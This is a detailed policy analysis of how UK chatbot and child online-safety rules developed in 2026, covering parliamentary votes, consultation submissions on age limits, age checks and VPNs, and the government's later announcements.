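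A peer who introduced himself as director of the Free Speech Union, a post held by Lord Young of Acton, raised a different objection. He feared that ministers would make chatbot companies suppress "grossly offensive" material, and mentioned a man jailed for eight weeks in 2024 for reposting three memes. He also asked whether companies would have to scan what people typed to chatbots on their own devices. He said the Online Safety Act already lets Ofcom require companies to scan for certain illegal material, even on private messaging apps.

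The enacted section gives Young's fear about scanning some basis, because it expressly allows ministers to extend Ofcom's powers to issue notices about terrorism and child sexual abuse content to AI services. It does not mention such notices for offensive jokes, although the general power to amend the Act is wider than the examples listed. De Wolfe's report of Hanson's reply includes nothing about scanning. Young said that if chatbots posed specific dangers, the government should put its remedies in a bill so that Parliament could weigh them against free speech. Kidron wanted far stricter rules than Young, but she also thought Parliament should write them.

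The government's main defence was the need for speed. Starmer argued that the law had to adapt more quickly because technology was changing so fast, according to Computing's *Government seeks sweeping powers to tackle online harms*. Hanson told peers that the government would consult before making regulations and that the House could reject them, so Kidron was wrong to say that Parliament would have no oversight. But peers who wanted stronger rules could use that power only by voting down the weaker ones, which would leave chatbots unregulated for longer.

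Experts who spoke to Tech Policy Press said the powers in the two bills could change a significant proportion of the Online Safety Act in ways nobody could yet predict. That uncertainty comes from the powers' flexibility. Detailed offences would have been easier to debate but harder to correct if the technology changed, as had happened with the Act itself.

### The votes on 18 March

Before the first vote, Kidron said that 45 expert organisations supported her amendments and that she believed they had written to all peers. The number suggests wide support among campaigners, but she did not name the organisations in her speech, so it does not show where any particular charity stood. She also said she believed the Conservative front bench was allowing a free vote, meaning the party would not tell its members how to vote.

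Peers approved Amendment 422D by 203 votes to 148 (UK Parliament). Of the Conservatives who voted, 79 supported it and two, the Earl of Leicester and Lord Young of Acton, opposed it. Davies was not listed as voting either way. Three Labour peers voted against their own government. Both Green peers who voted supported Kidron. This is the first evidence of a Green position on chatbots, since the party did not appear in the February coverage.

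Peers voted on the government's clause later in the same sitting, when many had left, and passed it by 83 to 64. Kidron, Clement-Jones, Davies and Young all voted against it, for different reasons.

| Group | Kidron's Amendment 422D, 18 March | Government's Amendment 429B, 18 March | Insisting on Kidron's amendments, 16 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 79–2 | 0–37 | 46–0 |
| Liberal Democrat | 46–0 | 0–13 | 37–0 |
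| Crossbench | 45–1 | 0–11 | 23–2 |
| Labour | 3–142 | 81–0 | 1–117 |
| Bishops | 9–0 | 0–0 | 1–0 |
| Others | 21–3 | 2–3 | 7–2 |
| **Total** | **203–148** | **83–64** | **115–121** |

Each pair of figures shows votes for and against. The opposition parties and crossbenchers had enough peers in the House earlier that day to defeat the government's clause, but most of them did not stay for the vote. Only 13 Liberal Democrats voted against it, compared with the 46 who had supported Kidron. Russell and Colville had both spoken against the clause, but neither is listed as voting.

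Kidron had asked peers to tell the government that if it could not accept her amendments, it should come back with something narrower that the authorities could enforce. A peer could therefore vote for Amendment 422D without supporting five-year prison sentences. Some of the 203 who voted for it probably wanted the offences as written, and others wanted the government to propose something better.

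The Commons still had to agree before it could become illegal to supply chatbots that promote terrorism, although LBC's headline said the vote "will make it illegal".

### The Commons' answer and the vote on 16 April

The Lords made 532 amendments to the bill, 27 of which the government had opposed (House of Commons Library, 2026). MPs considered the amendments on 14 April, in a debate that also covered fly-tipping, pornography and the banning of extremist groups. One MP asked Jones why the government would not support Kidron's approach of making products safe before they reach the market. Jones agreed that concern about chatbots was growing, but said the new power would bring them within the Act's rules on illegal activity.

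The Commons rejected Kidron's amendments and instead proposed requiring the technology secretary, or whichever minister held the power, to report to Parliament by 31 December 2026 on the government's progress with the regulations. Ministers would not have to report if they laid draft regulations before then.

Kidron told the Lords on 16 April that ministers had agreed to meet her only after tabling this offer, and that she had been "met with process, not action" (Parallel Parliament). Clement-Jones said the report would "protect absolutely no one today". He complained that the government had dropped the idea of making senior managers liable and was still ignoring designs that foster emotional dependence in children (Parallel Parliament). Baroness Butler-Sloss, a crossbencher, said ministers were well-meaning but "weak on action".

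Hanson replied that everyone wanted to protect children and disagreed only about how best to do it (quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). This was only partly true, because Kidron's amendments also covered legal harms to children that the government's clause could not reach.

She moved that the Lords insist on her amendments, which would have sent them back to the Commons. She was again partly bargaining, since she said she wanted to give the government "one more opportunity" to work with her. She lost by six votes (UK Parliament).

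She received 88 fewer votes than in March, mostly because earlier supporters did not vote rather than because they changed their minds. The government's side had 27 fewer. Seven more votes for her would have kept the offences alive. No Conservative voted against her, but only 46 voted for her. As 123 Conservatives had voted for their own party's motion on Iranian organisations 24 minutes earlier, at least 77 of them did not vote on chatbots. The vote lists do not show whether party managers had encouraged them to stay away.

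The Liberal Democrats were more consistent, with 41 voting on Iran and 37 then voting for Kidron. Their support in both March and April is good evidence that the party wanted wider rules for chatbots than the government had offered. The Conservative position is less clear, because the front bench opposed the government's power and criticised Kidron's offences but offered no chatbot proposal of its own in these debates.

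The Lords last voted on the children's bill on 28 April. They rejected a challenge to the Commons' final terms by 91 votes to 181 and accepted amendments on social media restrictions for under-16s, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Lords agree amendment requiring under-16 social media restrictions* (2026). That vote settled a different dispute and is weak evidence of what peers thought of chatbots.

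### What became law

Both bills became law on 29 April. Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act contains the government's power, and section 249 the duty to report on progress. The Commons had offered that duty in place of Kidron's amendments, so its presence in the Act confirms that the offences she proposed did not become law.

Lawyers' notes are not always reliable on this point. RPC still described the offences as a proposed amendment on 11 June, six weeks after the Act had passed. Stephenson Harwood, by contrast, described new powers that the government was expected to use.

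Section 250 of the Act bears on Davies's question about liability. Since 29 June, it has made an organisation guilty of any crime a senior manager commits while acting within their authority, except for some conduct that takes place entirely abroad. The section would make it easier to prosecute a chatbot company if Parliament or ministers later created a suitable offence, but it does not create one.

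The government's power came into force as soon as the bill became law. Under section 216A, ministers may not change the Online Safety Act's definition of harm, and if they regulate services based abroad, they must apply the test of UK links that the Act already uses for social networks and search engines.

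## What groups told the government's consultation on children's lives online

The government's consultation "Growing up in the online world" ran from 2 March to 26 May 2026 and received 116,211 responses. The Children's Commissioner for England wanted to stop companies offering chatbots to under-18s until they had proved the chatbots safe. The Internet Watch Foundation wanted a minimum age as well as limits on what chatbots can do. Open Rights Group opposed the age checks that either proposal would need, though its submission did not discuss chatbots.

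### What the government asked and who answered

DSIT's consultation paper, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), contained five questions about chatbots. They covered the benefits for children, the riskiest features, which functions should have a minimum age, whether chatbots should have age limits at all, and the likely effects. Ministers had already committed to duties on illegal content, so these questions were mostly about risks from how chatbots behave, such as emotional dependence.

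DSIT acknowledged that the evidence was limited, citing a 2025 review led by Professor Amy Orben that found a lack of high-quality evidence on whether social media, smartphones or chatbots affect children's mental health. The department was testing social media bans, curfews and daily limits with 13- to 15-year-olds, but the trials it described did not cover chatbots.

Anyone could fill in the full questionnaire or send an email. Parents and people aged up to 21 had questionnaires of their own, and Savanta put the same questions to nationally representative panels. DSIT counted the responses by route:

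| Route | Responses | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' questionnaire | 39,116 | Parents and carers who chose to |
| Campaign emails | 33,141 | People who sent a campaign's standard text |
| Full questionnaire | 24,534 | Anyone who chose to |
| Children and young people's panel | 9,017 | Representative sample |
| Children and young people's questionnaire | 5,113 | People up to 21 who chose to |
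| Parents' panel | 5,011 | Representative sample |
| Other emails | 279 | Often charities, companies and other organisations |

The two panels supplied about 12% of responses. Everyone else chose to respond, so they are not a representative sample of the public. In the full questionnaire, 68% of those who answered a question about their work said they worked with children in education. DSIT also knew that poorer families were under-represented.

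The campaign emails show how many people one campaign could mobilise, but not what each sender thought about chatbots. The standard text was mainly about social media. Its only mention of AI was a request for ministers to restrict features that could expose children to manipulation or lead them to form attachments.

In the full questionnaire, 77% of those who answered wanted some restriction on children's use of chatbots and 19% wanted none. Among parents the figures were 90% and 8%, so the result depended heavily on who responded. When asked which features were riskiest, 82% chose imitating romantic relationships and 82% chose giving false or misleading answers. An age limit that covered only companion chatbots would do little about false answers, because children also get them from general-purpose assistants.

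The organisations' own submissions are better evidence of what each group wanted than these totals or the February statements. Press statements are short and cover a subject the group chose, whereas the consultation asked everyone the same questions and left room for reasons. A group that skipped the chatbot questions therefore gave some indication of its priorities. Officials read each of the 279 individual emails themselves, but used an AI tool called Consult to sort the questionnaire's written answers into themes.

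### No chatbots for under-18s until companies prove them safe

The Children's Commissioner, Dame Rachel de Souza, made a stricter demand than any other children's organisation whose submission is discussed here. In *Growing up in the online world* (2026), she asked for a minimum age of 18 for any online service with risky features, including chatbots. A company could avoid the age limit by removing the features or proving that it had dealt with the harm. DSIT had listed twelve chatbot features, from flattery to memory of earlier conversations, and she considered all of them risky for children.

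She also wanted new legislation to bring every AI product under the Online Safety Act and British product safety standards. Companies would have to show that their products were safe and supportive for children before offering them to children in the UK. These demands went well beyond the illegal content duties and her February statement, in which she only welcomed the closing of legal loopholes.

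De Souza's main argument is that companies should carry the burden of proof, because little is known about how chatbots affect children. She compared chatbots with social media, which children had used for years before Parliament regulated it. She therefore sees the thin evidence that DSIT described as a reason for caution rather than delay.

That is a reasonable principle for a new product aimed at children, but her version has two weaknesses. She declined to discuss the benefits of chatbots while they remained untested. Regulators that require proof before a product goes on sale, such as medicines regulators, normally weigh benefits against risks, because almost nothing useful is free of risk. She also left the standard of proof to a future framework. A company can test whether its chatbot gives dangerous dieting advice, but it would struggle to prove that no child will become too attached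 to it.

De Souza was firmest about emotional support, saying children should not seek it from AI "under any circumstances". She wants families, schools and trained professionals to provide it instead. Some charities and other civil society groups told DSIT that chatbots can help vulnerable children feel less lonely and support them through difficult periods. De Souza's approach works for children who have such people to turn to, but in the Internet Matters survey nearly a quarter of vulnerable children said they used chatbots because they had no one else to speak to.

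### Limits on features and age-appropriate design

Internet Matters (2026) opposed a blanket ban on categories of service for under-16s. It argued that the government should consider how to make the services children use safe and suitable, and not simply which services to keep them away from. It wanted every service that children use to demonstrate that its minimum age, features, default settings and safeguards suit the children it admits. It also asked for limits on the riskiest features and urgent action on AI services.

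Internet Matters and de Souza both want companies to justify their products. De Souza would keep children out until a company had done so, while Internet Matters was reluctant to give up the benefits in the meantime. It pointed out that children with additional needs benefit more from being online than other children but also suffer more harm. In its research, 79% of them had experienced at least one kind of online harm, compared with 63% of other children. A ban would remove the harms but also the benefits, which these children would miss most.

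DSIT listed the NSPCC as a respondent without giving the charity's views on chatbots, but the campaign email offers one indication of them. The NSPCC and 40 other children's organisations signed a joint statement of principles, which the email cites as recommending restrictions on AI features that risk attachment or manipulation. In February the charity's main demand on AI had been for technology to block illegal images, so by the spring it was also backing action on legal but harmful design.

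The Molly Rose Foundation's *Our Consultation Response* listed chatbots among the services where young people face preventable harm and called for urgent, decisive action. In its February roadmap, the foundation had already asked for testing before release and limits on under-16s' access to chatbots with human personas.

The 5Rights Foundation argued in *Growing up in the online world consultation* (2026) that policy must "move beyond narrow 'harms' framings" and fit the way children develop. This suggests different rules for different ages, which is hard to reconcile with a single age limit of 18.

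Other groups that emailed DSIT proposed different age limits. Some would bar under-13s from higher-risk services such as companion chatbots and let older children use them with protections. Others wanted to restrict companion chatbots to adults, and some wanted to keep under-16s off chatbots altogether. One respondent asked for independent safety tests before release and monitoring afterwards. Companies and techUK mostly preferred rules aimed at the riskiest products.

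| Respondent | Age limit for chatbots | Limits on features | Proof or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Commissioner | 18, until proven safe | Considered all twelve listed features risky | Proof of safety before a company can reach UK children |
| Internet Watch Foundation | Yes, with no single age given | Yes, above all on sexual content | Legal requirement for product testing |
| Internet Matters | One that suits the service, not a blanket ban | Yes, on the riskiest | Companies to demonstrate that safeguards are suitable |
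| Open Rights Group | None proposed; opposed wider age checks | None proposed for chatbots | None proposed for chatbots |

### The Internet Watch Foundation on chatbots and abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026) told DSIT it supported both a minimum age for chatbots and restrictions on particular features. It described three dangers:

- **Sexual conversation with children.** Some companies market companion chatbots for sexual gratification, and a chatbot may steer a child towards sex even if the child did not raise it. The IWF compared the flattery that follows with grooming.
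- **Simulated abuse.** Its analysts had found chatbots modelled as children that encouraged users to act out abuse.
- **Abuse images.** Over two months in 2025 the analysts dealt with 17 reports of AI-generated images on one chatbot site, most of which showed girls aged 11 to 13. They later found chatbot pages with pictures of real, identified victims.

The IWF could not test whether the chatbots had generated any of these images, because that was outside its legal remit. Its evidence shows that chatbot sites displayed criminal material, but not that their models would produce it on request. This matters because the government's new power concerns content that AI services generate. The limit on the IWF's remit is also an argument for compulsory testing, since the organisation best placed to find the images is not allowed to investigate where they came from.

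An age limit would help with only the first danger, because the users who act out abuse with a simulated child, or collect the images, may well be adults. The IWF therefore objected to age limits as the main solution, and added that children are still at risk after they turn 16. Children aged 14 to 17 are the biggest users of Report Remove, a service it runs with the NSPCC to help young people get sexual images of themselves taken down. De Souza made a similar point in asking for a limit of 18. Much of the public debate was about under-16s, but these two submissions suggest that a limit of 16 would leave out many of the children at risk.

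With other organisations that work against child sexual abuse, the IWF also submitted a longer list of joint recommendations. The groups welcomed section 216A and urged ministers to use it to bring chatbots into the Act. They also wanted further changes to the law:

- risk assessments and transparency notices for chatbots
- a legal requirement for robust product testing
- penalties for companies that fail to manage the risks they find
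- a duty to direct users to help when a conversation turns to child sexual abuse
- action against chatbots that simulate the crime of sexual communication with a child

The last request covers a likely gap. No real child takes part in such roleplay, so it may not count as illegal content.

The same groups rated how much each of their proposals would do against five kinds of abuse. They expected chatbot regulation to help partially against grooming and sexual extortion, and to a limited extent against livestreamed abuse, the circulation of known images, and sexual images that children are led to make of themselves. They rated age-based limits on risky features, such as messages from strangers, much higher. The IWF sees greater dangers than chatbots for now, and its own three priorities were safeguards in encrypted messaging, warnings aimed at potential offenders, and software that blocks nude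 images on children's devices.

### The case against checking everyone's age

Open Rights Group's *Growing up in an online world* makes the fullest argument against age checks. It does not mention chatbots, but any age limit on them would depend on the same technology. The paper argues that a service has to check everybody to keep children out, so adults must give documents or facial scans to private companies, which can lose or misuse the data. It adds that determined children get past the checks anyway, often with a VPN, and that the government then comes under pressure to restrict VPNs as well.

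DSIT largely accepted the first step of this argument. It said in its consultation paper that enforcing a minimum age for social media might require adults to prove their age too, with some loss of privacy and convenience. A service cannot tell which users are children without making some judgement about every user's age.

Supporters of age assurance reply that a company can form that view without asking everyone for a passport. Australia, which has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025, lets companies estimate age from a face or infer it from how someone uses an account. Its regulator encourages companies to ask for a document only if those methods give an unclear result, so most adults might never have to show one.

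This reply weakens the first step but does not refute it. Inferring a chatbot user's age from their behaviour could involve analysing private conversations. A year-long trial for the Australian government found that age assurance could be private, efficient and effective, but that face estimates were less reliable for people close to the age limit. Young adults would therefore have to produce documents more often than older adults. The Age Check Certification Scheme, the company that ran the trial, certifies age-check products, so it has an interest in their wider use.

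Some supporters want stricter age checks than Australia's. The IWF and its partners wrote in their joint recommendations that how well minimum ages work depends on going beyond both self-declaration and age estimation. If ministers followed that advice, more adults would have to prove their age with documents, as Open Rights Group fears.

Open Rights Group calls all of these age checks "digital ID checks" because it says the technology in practice links people's identities to their accounts. The label fits a passport scan better than an age estimate from a face, which can be made without knowing the person's name.

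### Whether age-check companies can protect the data

Open Rights Group offered several pieces of evidence that the companies cannot keep people's data safe:

- An open letter from 371 security and privacy academics in 29 countries, who said that the technologies now in use are ineffective and carry significant risks.
- A breach at the messaging service Discord, which may have exposed the ID photos of 70,000 users.
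- A fine of €950,000 that Spain's data protection authority imposed on Yoti, one of the best-known age-check companies.
- Work by security researchers who reported that a Yoti app tracked users without their consent.

The Discord breach is the most persuasive of the four because critics had warned of this kind of accident. The fine shows that a regulator found fault with a leading company, but also that existing law can punish misconduct. None of the four shows how often age checks go wrong. Ofcom estimates that adult sites with age checks get 7.8 million UK visitors a day, so even a low failure rate could affect many people.

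Supporters of age checks propose designs that would share less personal data. Many respondents, from charities to online companies, told DSIT they favoured a single check by a phone or app store, which would then pass a token to each app. Meta had proposed a similar system to Parliament. Fewer companies would then hold copies of users' passports. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can also confirm that a user is old enough without revealing the data used to prove it.

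The system supporters describe could remove much of the risk that critics see in companies' current practices. But a company that already collects documents may have little reason to change, so the law would have to require the safer system.

Open Rights Group wants such a requirement. It repeated its call for a regulatory scheme with high standards for age-check companies, which the companies' trade body also supports. The group says DSIT did not reply to its letter about the scheme. DSIT had meanwhile arranged to host an April event with the NSPCC on AI and childhood, which gives some support to the complaint that ministers listened more to children's charities than to civil-liberties groups.

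Some people who want more age checks also supported firmer standards. De Souza asked for independent evaluation of the companies that check ages and for openness about how their systems work. Some charities and other groups asked DSIT for minimum accuracy levels and certification. Data protection law already applies to the companies, but fines come after the damage, while a scheme of this kind could set conditions before they collect anyone's passport. Firmer standards have the widest support of any proposal in the dispute over age checks and would weaken child safety the least.

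This would only partly satisfy Open Rights Group, which says that even with a perfectly secure check, a person would need a third party's approval to read something lawful. It argues that this restricts free expression, including for children, who have a right to seek information under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. It gives the example of young people with cystic fibrosis, whose doctors often advise them not to meet others with the condition because of the risk of infection. For them, an online group may be the only safe way to talk to someone else who has it.

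That example is a strong argument against keeping teenagers off social networks. It applies less directly to chatbots, which do not connect patients with each other, though a teenager may still want to ask one a private question about health or sexuality.

### Whether the checks keep children out

Open Rights Group cites an Internet Matters survey in which 32% of children had bypassed an age check, along with reports from Australia of teenagers using disguises or their parents' accounts. It concludes that checks mainly help prevent accidents, such as a child stumbling across pornography, and that parental controls or filters could do much the same. It also warns that checks may create false confidence. Parents may not discuss a service that they think their child cannot use, and a company that assumes all its users are adults has less reason to make the service safe for children.

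The 32% figure is weaker evidence against age checks than it looks. As quoted by the group, it does not separate children who typed in a false date of birth from those who defeated a face scan, and ministers do not count a typed date of birth as age assurance. The survey also cannot show how many children tried a check, failed and gave up.

The Children's Commissioner has newer evidence on pornography sites, which have had to use highly effective checks since July 2025. In a poll of 13- to 17-year-olds in April 2026, 4% said they had tried to visit one in the previous three months, and another 5% were unsure or preferred not to say. Some of those who tried succeeded, but too few had tried to give a reliable success rate. Teenagers may also under-report this, so the poll does not show whether the checks work.

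De Souza thinks children will always find ways round rules, online and offline, but that this is no reason not to have rules. She proposes judging age checks only by whether children can get in. No method would pass if that meant keeping out every child. It would be more useful to measure how much a check reduces children's use of a service and whether the children it turns away go somewhere worse, as several respondents feared. A teenager shut out of a mainstream chatbot might turn to one whose makers ignore British law, which many supporters of age limits would presumably consider worse.

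### From age checks to VPN limits

Open Rights Group is right that age checks led to pressure for restrictions on VPNs. Daily VPN users in the UK rose from about 650,000 before the July 2025 age checks to a peak of more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then gradually fell. DSIT published these figures in the consultation paper and asked whether everyone should have to pass an age check to use a VPN. The House of Lords had already voted for its own limits on VPN use.

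It is much less clear that children caused the rise in VPN use. DSIT said early evidence did not suggest that they had, and adults who dislike showing their documents also have a reason to use a VPN. Internet Matters found that 8% of children had used one in the past year, and 66% of those said they did so to protect their personal data. Some children may have been reluctant to admit another motive, but the figures do not support the idea of mass evasion by children.

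Open Rights Group argued that VPNs protect young people as well as adults, and that a ban would push determined teenagers towards tools that are harder to oversee, such as the anonymous browser Tor. It also said that children would be at greater risk of stalking, sexual exploitation and grooming without VPNs. The claim about grooming is weak, because a VPN can hide a child's location from a stalker but doesn't stop strangers from sending the child messages.

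De Souza agreed with much of the group's conclusion. In a February press statement, she had welcomed government action on VPNs that undermine safety protections. In her May submission, she wrote that ministers should not ban VPNs for children, and that VPNs needed age checks only if a provider's own risk assessment found a danger. She wants far more age checks but rejects a general limit on VPNs. More age checks could still lead to such a limit politically, as the privacy argument warns, but they don't logically require one.

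She would instead leave the responsibility with the website or app. She said a company can often tell that a visitor is using a VPN, and can use other data to judge whether the visitor is likely to be a child. VPN providers would not have to check their customers, but the simplest way for a cautious company to comply would be to demand proof of age from every VPN user, including adults who bought the VPN for privacy. She also wanted app stores and internet providers to keep children away from unsafe VPNs, which would require age checks there too. Her plan avoids a ban but would still cause some of the problems that worry Open Rights Group.

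### The joint statement against age gates

In May 2026, while the consultation was still open, 19 organisations signed Open Rights Group's *UK policymakers must prioritise addressing the roots of online harm*, a joint statement against age gates. They accepted that young people face real risks online but called access bans "blunt policy interventions" that would do little to help. The signatories fall into several groups:

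- **Rights and privacy campaigners:** Big Brother Watch, Defend Digital Me, Electronic Frontier Foundation, Global Partners Digital, Index on Censorship, NO2ID, Open Rights Group and Privacymatters
- **Internet and privacy technology organisations:** Internet Society, Mozilla, Proton, Tor Project and Tuta
- **VPN companies and their trade body:** ExpressVPN, IPVanish, Mullvad VPN and the VPN Trust Initiative
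- **Video game campaigners:** Gamers Voice and Stop Killing Games

Mozilla and Proton also sell VPNs, so five of the signatories earn money from them, and a sixth represents the industry. Under an age limit, these companies would lose their younger customers and have to pay to check the ages of the rest. The checks would also damage their main selling point, since people buy a VPN to reveal less about themselves. Open Rights Group's statement lists the companies but doesn't mention this financial interest.

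The VPN companies have an obvious commercial reason to oppose limits on VPNs, but their opposition to age checks in general is harder to dismiss as self-interest. The surge in VPN use in the summer of 2025 suggests that age checks on other websites increase VPN sales, so a company that cared only about revenue might welcome checks everywhere except on its own product. The campaign groups that signed, which do not sell VPNs, had made similar arguments about privacy.

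The statement also objects that if the law requires age checks across the internet, the companies that run app stores and operating systems may come to control who can use what. This is a difficulty for supporters of the single check on a phone, because the design that best protects documents would also give Apple and Google more influence. Ministers could limit this influence by requiring phones to accept age tokens from several providers, and some respondents asked DSIT for systems that work together in this way.

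Instead of age gates, the signatories wanted the government to tackle the mass collection of personal data, the advertising that depends on it, and practices that make platforms hard to leave. They asked for services that respect users' rights by default but did not propose specific laws. Open Rights Group was more concrete in its own submission. It suggested phasing out advertising based on detailed profiles of users, letting people move between social networks without losing their contacts, giving them control over what their feeds show, and exempting small community sites from some of the rules.

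The signatories wrote these proposals with social media in mind. An advertising-funded network earns more the longer people scroll, so a limit on profiling could weaken its incentive to keep them there. But a companion chatbot can make its money from subscriptions, so it can profit without advertisers when a lonely user keeps coming back. The freedom to switch would also do little for a child attached to one character. The signatories offered a serious alternative to age limits on social networks, but proposed little for the chatbots that most worried the children's organisations.

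## Which demands the government had met by December 2026

By 8 December 2026, no standalone chatbot yet had to meet the illegal content duties that ministers had promised in February. The government had taken the power to impose the duties and was asking how to use that power. It had also announced a ban on sexual chatbots for under-18s and compulsory breaks for children using other chatbots, but neither measure was in force.

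The government had committed to the social media ban that the Conservatives had demanded, and had decided against the limits on VPNs that Big Brother Watch opposed. It had promised children's charities a law to block nude images on children's devices. It had not agreed to Baroness Kidron's demands for a criminal offence for chatbot companies and a new way for parents to complain.

### The statement of 15 June

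Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told the Commons on 15 June that the government would stop companies offering social media to under-16s. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Social Media Ban for Under-16s* (2026), she planned to follow Australia's model, hold a vote by the end of the year and start the ban in early 2027. She also planned to ban livestreaming and contact with strangers for under-16s on other services, including games.

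She announced that under-18s would lose access to chatbots that offer sexualised content, and that general-purpose chatbots would have to restrict the same function. She was still assessing therapy chatbots, some of which she thought might have benefits, and promised MPs another statement in July.

The Children's Commissioner, Dame Rachel de Souza, had asked for a minimum age of 18 for every chatbot with risky features until its maker proved it safe. Kendall credited her, among others, with raising the issue, but restricted only one kind of feature and left children free to use most chatbots.

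She also made the ban sound more complete than it was. She told MPs that Britain had that day become the first country to ban such chatbots for under-18s, and on 1 July she told them that "we have banned" these chatbots (Westminster Brief). Companies had no new legal duty on either date, because ministers still had to write the regulations. DSIT said in July that within a year it would introduce regulations beyond the social media ban.

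Kendall's Conservative shadow welcomed the social media ban and thanked Lord Nash for pursuing it, but suggested that Starmer had changed his mind because of a by-election that week. She asked whether the restriction on romantic chatbots would apply at 16 or 18, since people can legally consent to sex at 16. Her question was about how the rule would work, so it doesn't show whether her party supported it. Kendall chose 18 because she saw the chatbots as similar to pornography. That comparison fits explicit material but is weaker for a chatbot that talks about love and never about sex.

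The Liberal Democrat spokesperson wanted wider rules, saying her party's approach would deal with addictive features in chatbots generally, "not just the romantic companions or therapy bots" that Kendall had mentioned. She called Australia's approach "whack-a-mole", the word Open Rights Group had used about the February plan. She also said more than 40 charities and experts supported her party's alternative. Kendall replied that she could not tell whether the Liberal Democrats were for or against the ban, and did not address the point about chatbots.

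Some Labour MPs also had doubts. The chair of the science and technology committee pointed out that the social media ban would leave out generative AI. The Molly Rose Foundation had already warned in February that a ban would move harm to services it did not cover, including chatbots. Another Labour MP doubted that the ban would work but wanted action on companion chatbots, whose business model she described as keeping people online for as long as possible. Kendall promised in response to ban sexualised chatbots. That would not stop companies from prolonging conversations in other ways.

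The NSPCC, the Molly Rose Foundation and SWGfL had preferred other measures to a blanket social media ban, so the government sided with the Conservatives against several of the charities it had worked with. The Conservative shadow minister told MPs that Ian Russell, Molly's father, thought the policy wrong and cynically timed. This is a paraphrase by an opponent of the government, but it fits the foundation's earlier position.

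In *Liz Kendall's statement on children and social media*, Kendall responded to the charities' warning about a "cliff edge" at 16 by saying that companies would have to switch off livestreaming and contact with strangers by default for 16- and 17-year-olds.

### Which chatbots the ban would cover

Ministers and officials described the chatbot ban in several ways, and the differences affect which services it would reach:

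- Kendall told MPs that "romantic, or companion, sexualised chatbots" were wrong for children.
- The progress statement that the UK government published alongside her speech referred to features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction".
- Her letter to Ofcom, part of DSIT's *June progress statement*, promised to ban chatbots from offering under-18s "sexually explicit content".
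- In July, DSIT wrote of services that "primarily offer sexualised content", and said other chatbots could not offer children sexual role-play.

Kendall's words to MPs might cover a chatbot boyfriend that tells a 15-year-old every night that it loves her but never mentions sex, but the written versions probably would not. If ministers follow the written versions, the ban will miss many of the imitation romances that worried people in the consultation.

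CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), a law firm's note published ten days after the statement, reports a similar criticism. A ban on chatbots whose main purpose is sexual or romantic may not cover general companion apps, even though children can become dependent on them and users can create characters for intimate conversations. A company might also add a homework helper and argue that romance was no longer its product's main purpose. The second half of the government's plan would limit this, because general-purpose chatbots would also have to keep sexual features from children, but it would do little about dependence.

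CMS also questions where teenagers would go. After Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would restrict under-18s, several small developers built rival services for the teenagers it had turned away and advertised them on social media. The firm says such services are quick to build, cheap to run and generally far less safe.

This evidence is useful because it describes what happened after a real restriction, but CMS does not say how many teenagers moved. The restriction was also one company's decision rather than a law, so Character.AI's rivals broke no rule by accepting its former users. Under a legal ban, Ofcom could fine them or ask a court to block them, but it would have to find them first, and a small developer abroad could reopen under another name. The risk that teenagers will move to other services is therefore a good reason to enforce the ban against small services as well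 as well-known ones, but a weaker reason to let large companies offer sexual role-play to children.

CMS focuses more on how companies design chatbots. It cites the Department for Education's standards for AI products in schools, under which developers should not imply that a product has emotions or use phrases such as "No one else will understand". The chatbot boyfriend would break both rules even if it said nothing sexual. But the standards are for products used in education, and ministers had not proposed applying them to companion apps.

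### Compulsory breaks and mental health advice

On 1 July the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked Kendall to guarantee that Labour's change of leader would not delay the promised announcement on chatbots. Kendall said she would make the announcement. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports that the government published its further measures on 15 July.

DSIT said chatbots would have to introduce regular breaks for everyone under 18. An expert panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner would advise on how frequent and how long the breaks should be. Chatbots typically used in business or customer service would be exempt.

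The measure responds to a real concern. In the full questionnaire, 80% of respondents saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, and 59% of the 16- to 21-year-olds who answered the children's version wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations. A break could help a child who has lost track of time, but it would not stop the chatbot from remembering what she had confided or from saying afterwards that it had missed her. Internet Matters and the IWF had asked for limits on chatbots' risky features, but apart from sexual content, the government mostly limited the time children spend on them.

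Breaks might also interrupt children who are using a chatbot well. DSIT did not list school tutors among its exemptions, though it left the detailed definitions to the regulations.

On mental health, DSIT promised to work with regulators against chatbots that give children harmful advice, and said it might ban children from some services if other measures failed. It named the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which can act against a chatbot that claims to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. The MHRA probably could not act against a general assistant that made no medical claims, even if the assistant gave a child bad advice about eating, as in the case Chris Sherwood of the NSPCC described in February.

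DSIT also said that the Act already covers most of the chatbots children use most often, and that this coverage includes harmful content such as instructions for an eating disorder. But the Act can cover a chatbot without covering all of its answers, so the children's safety duties might not apply to some bad advice that a child gets from a regulated service.

Baljinder Bath, a children's law barrister, called the July announcement a "serviceable soundbite" that was "wholly lacking in detail", according to Today's Family Lawyer. Her first complaint was about the overnight social media curfew, which 16- and 17-year-olds will be able to switch off. Her criticism about the lack of detail also applies to the chatbot breaks, since nobody yet knew how long a break would last.

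### VPNs and age checks

The civil-liberties groups had their clearest success in the same July document. DSIT wrote that it would "not ban or age-gate VPNs", as Big Brother Watch had wanted since February.

Children's charities helped bring this about. DSIT quoted the NSPCC as saying that a ban would remove children's privacy protections "without making children meaningfully safer". techUK and the VPN company Kape Technologies raised similar objections. In the full questionnaire, 38% of respondents prioritised educating children about getting round the rules, and 34% prioritised restricting their access to VPNs. The margin was narrow and the respondents chose to take part, so the agreement between the NSPCC and the privacy campaigners was probably a better argument than the questionnaire result.

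The decision is not final. DSIT asked Ofcom to research how websites can detect VPN traffic and promised an update within a year of the social media ban taking effect. The department said it would act if companies failed to stop children getting round the rules.

Open Rights Group got much less of what it wanted on age checks. Ministers decided to extend the checks to social media and to sexual features in chatbots, without the compulsory standards the group wanted for age-check companies. When the Conservative shadow minister asked in June what would protect children's images during face scans, Kendall replied that the Act already has strict requirements about what companies collect and how they delete it.

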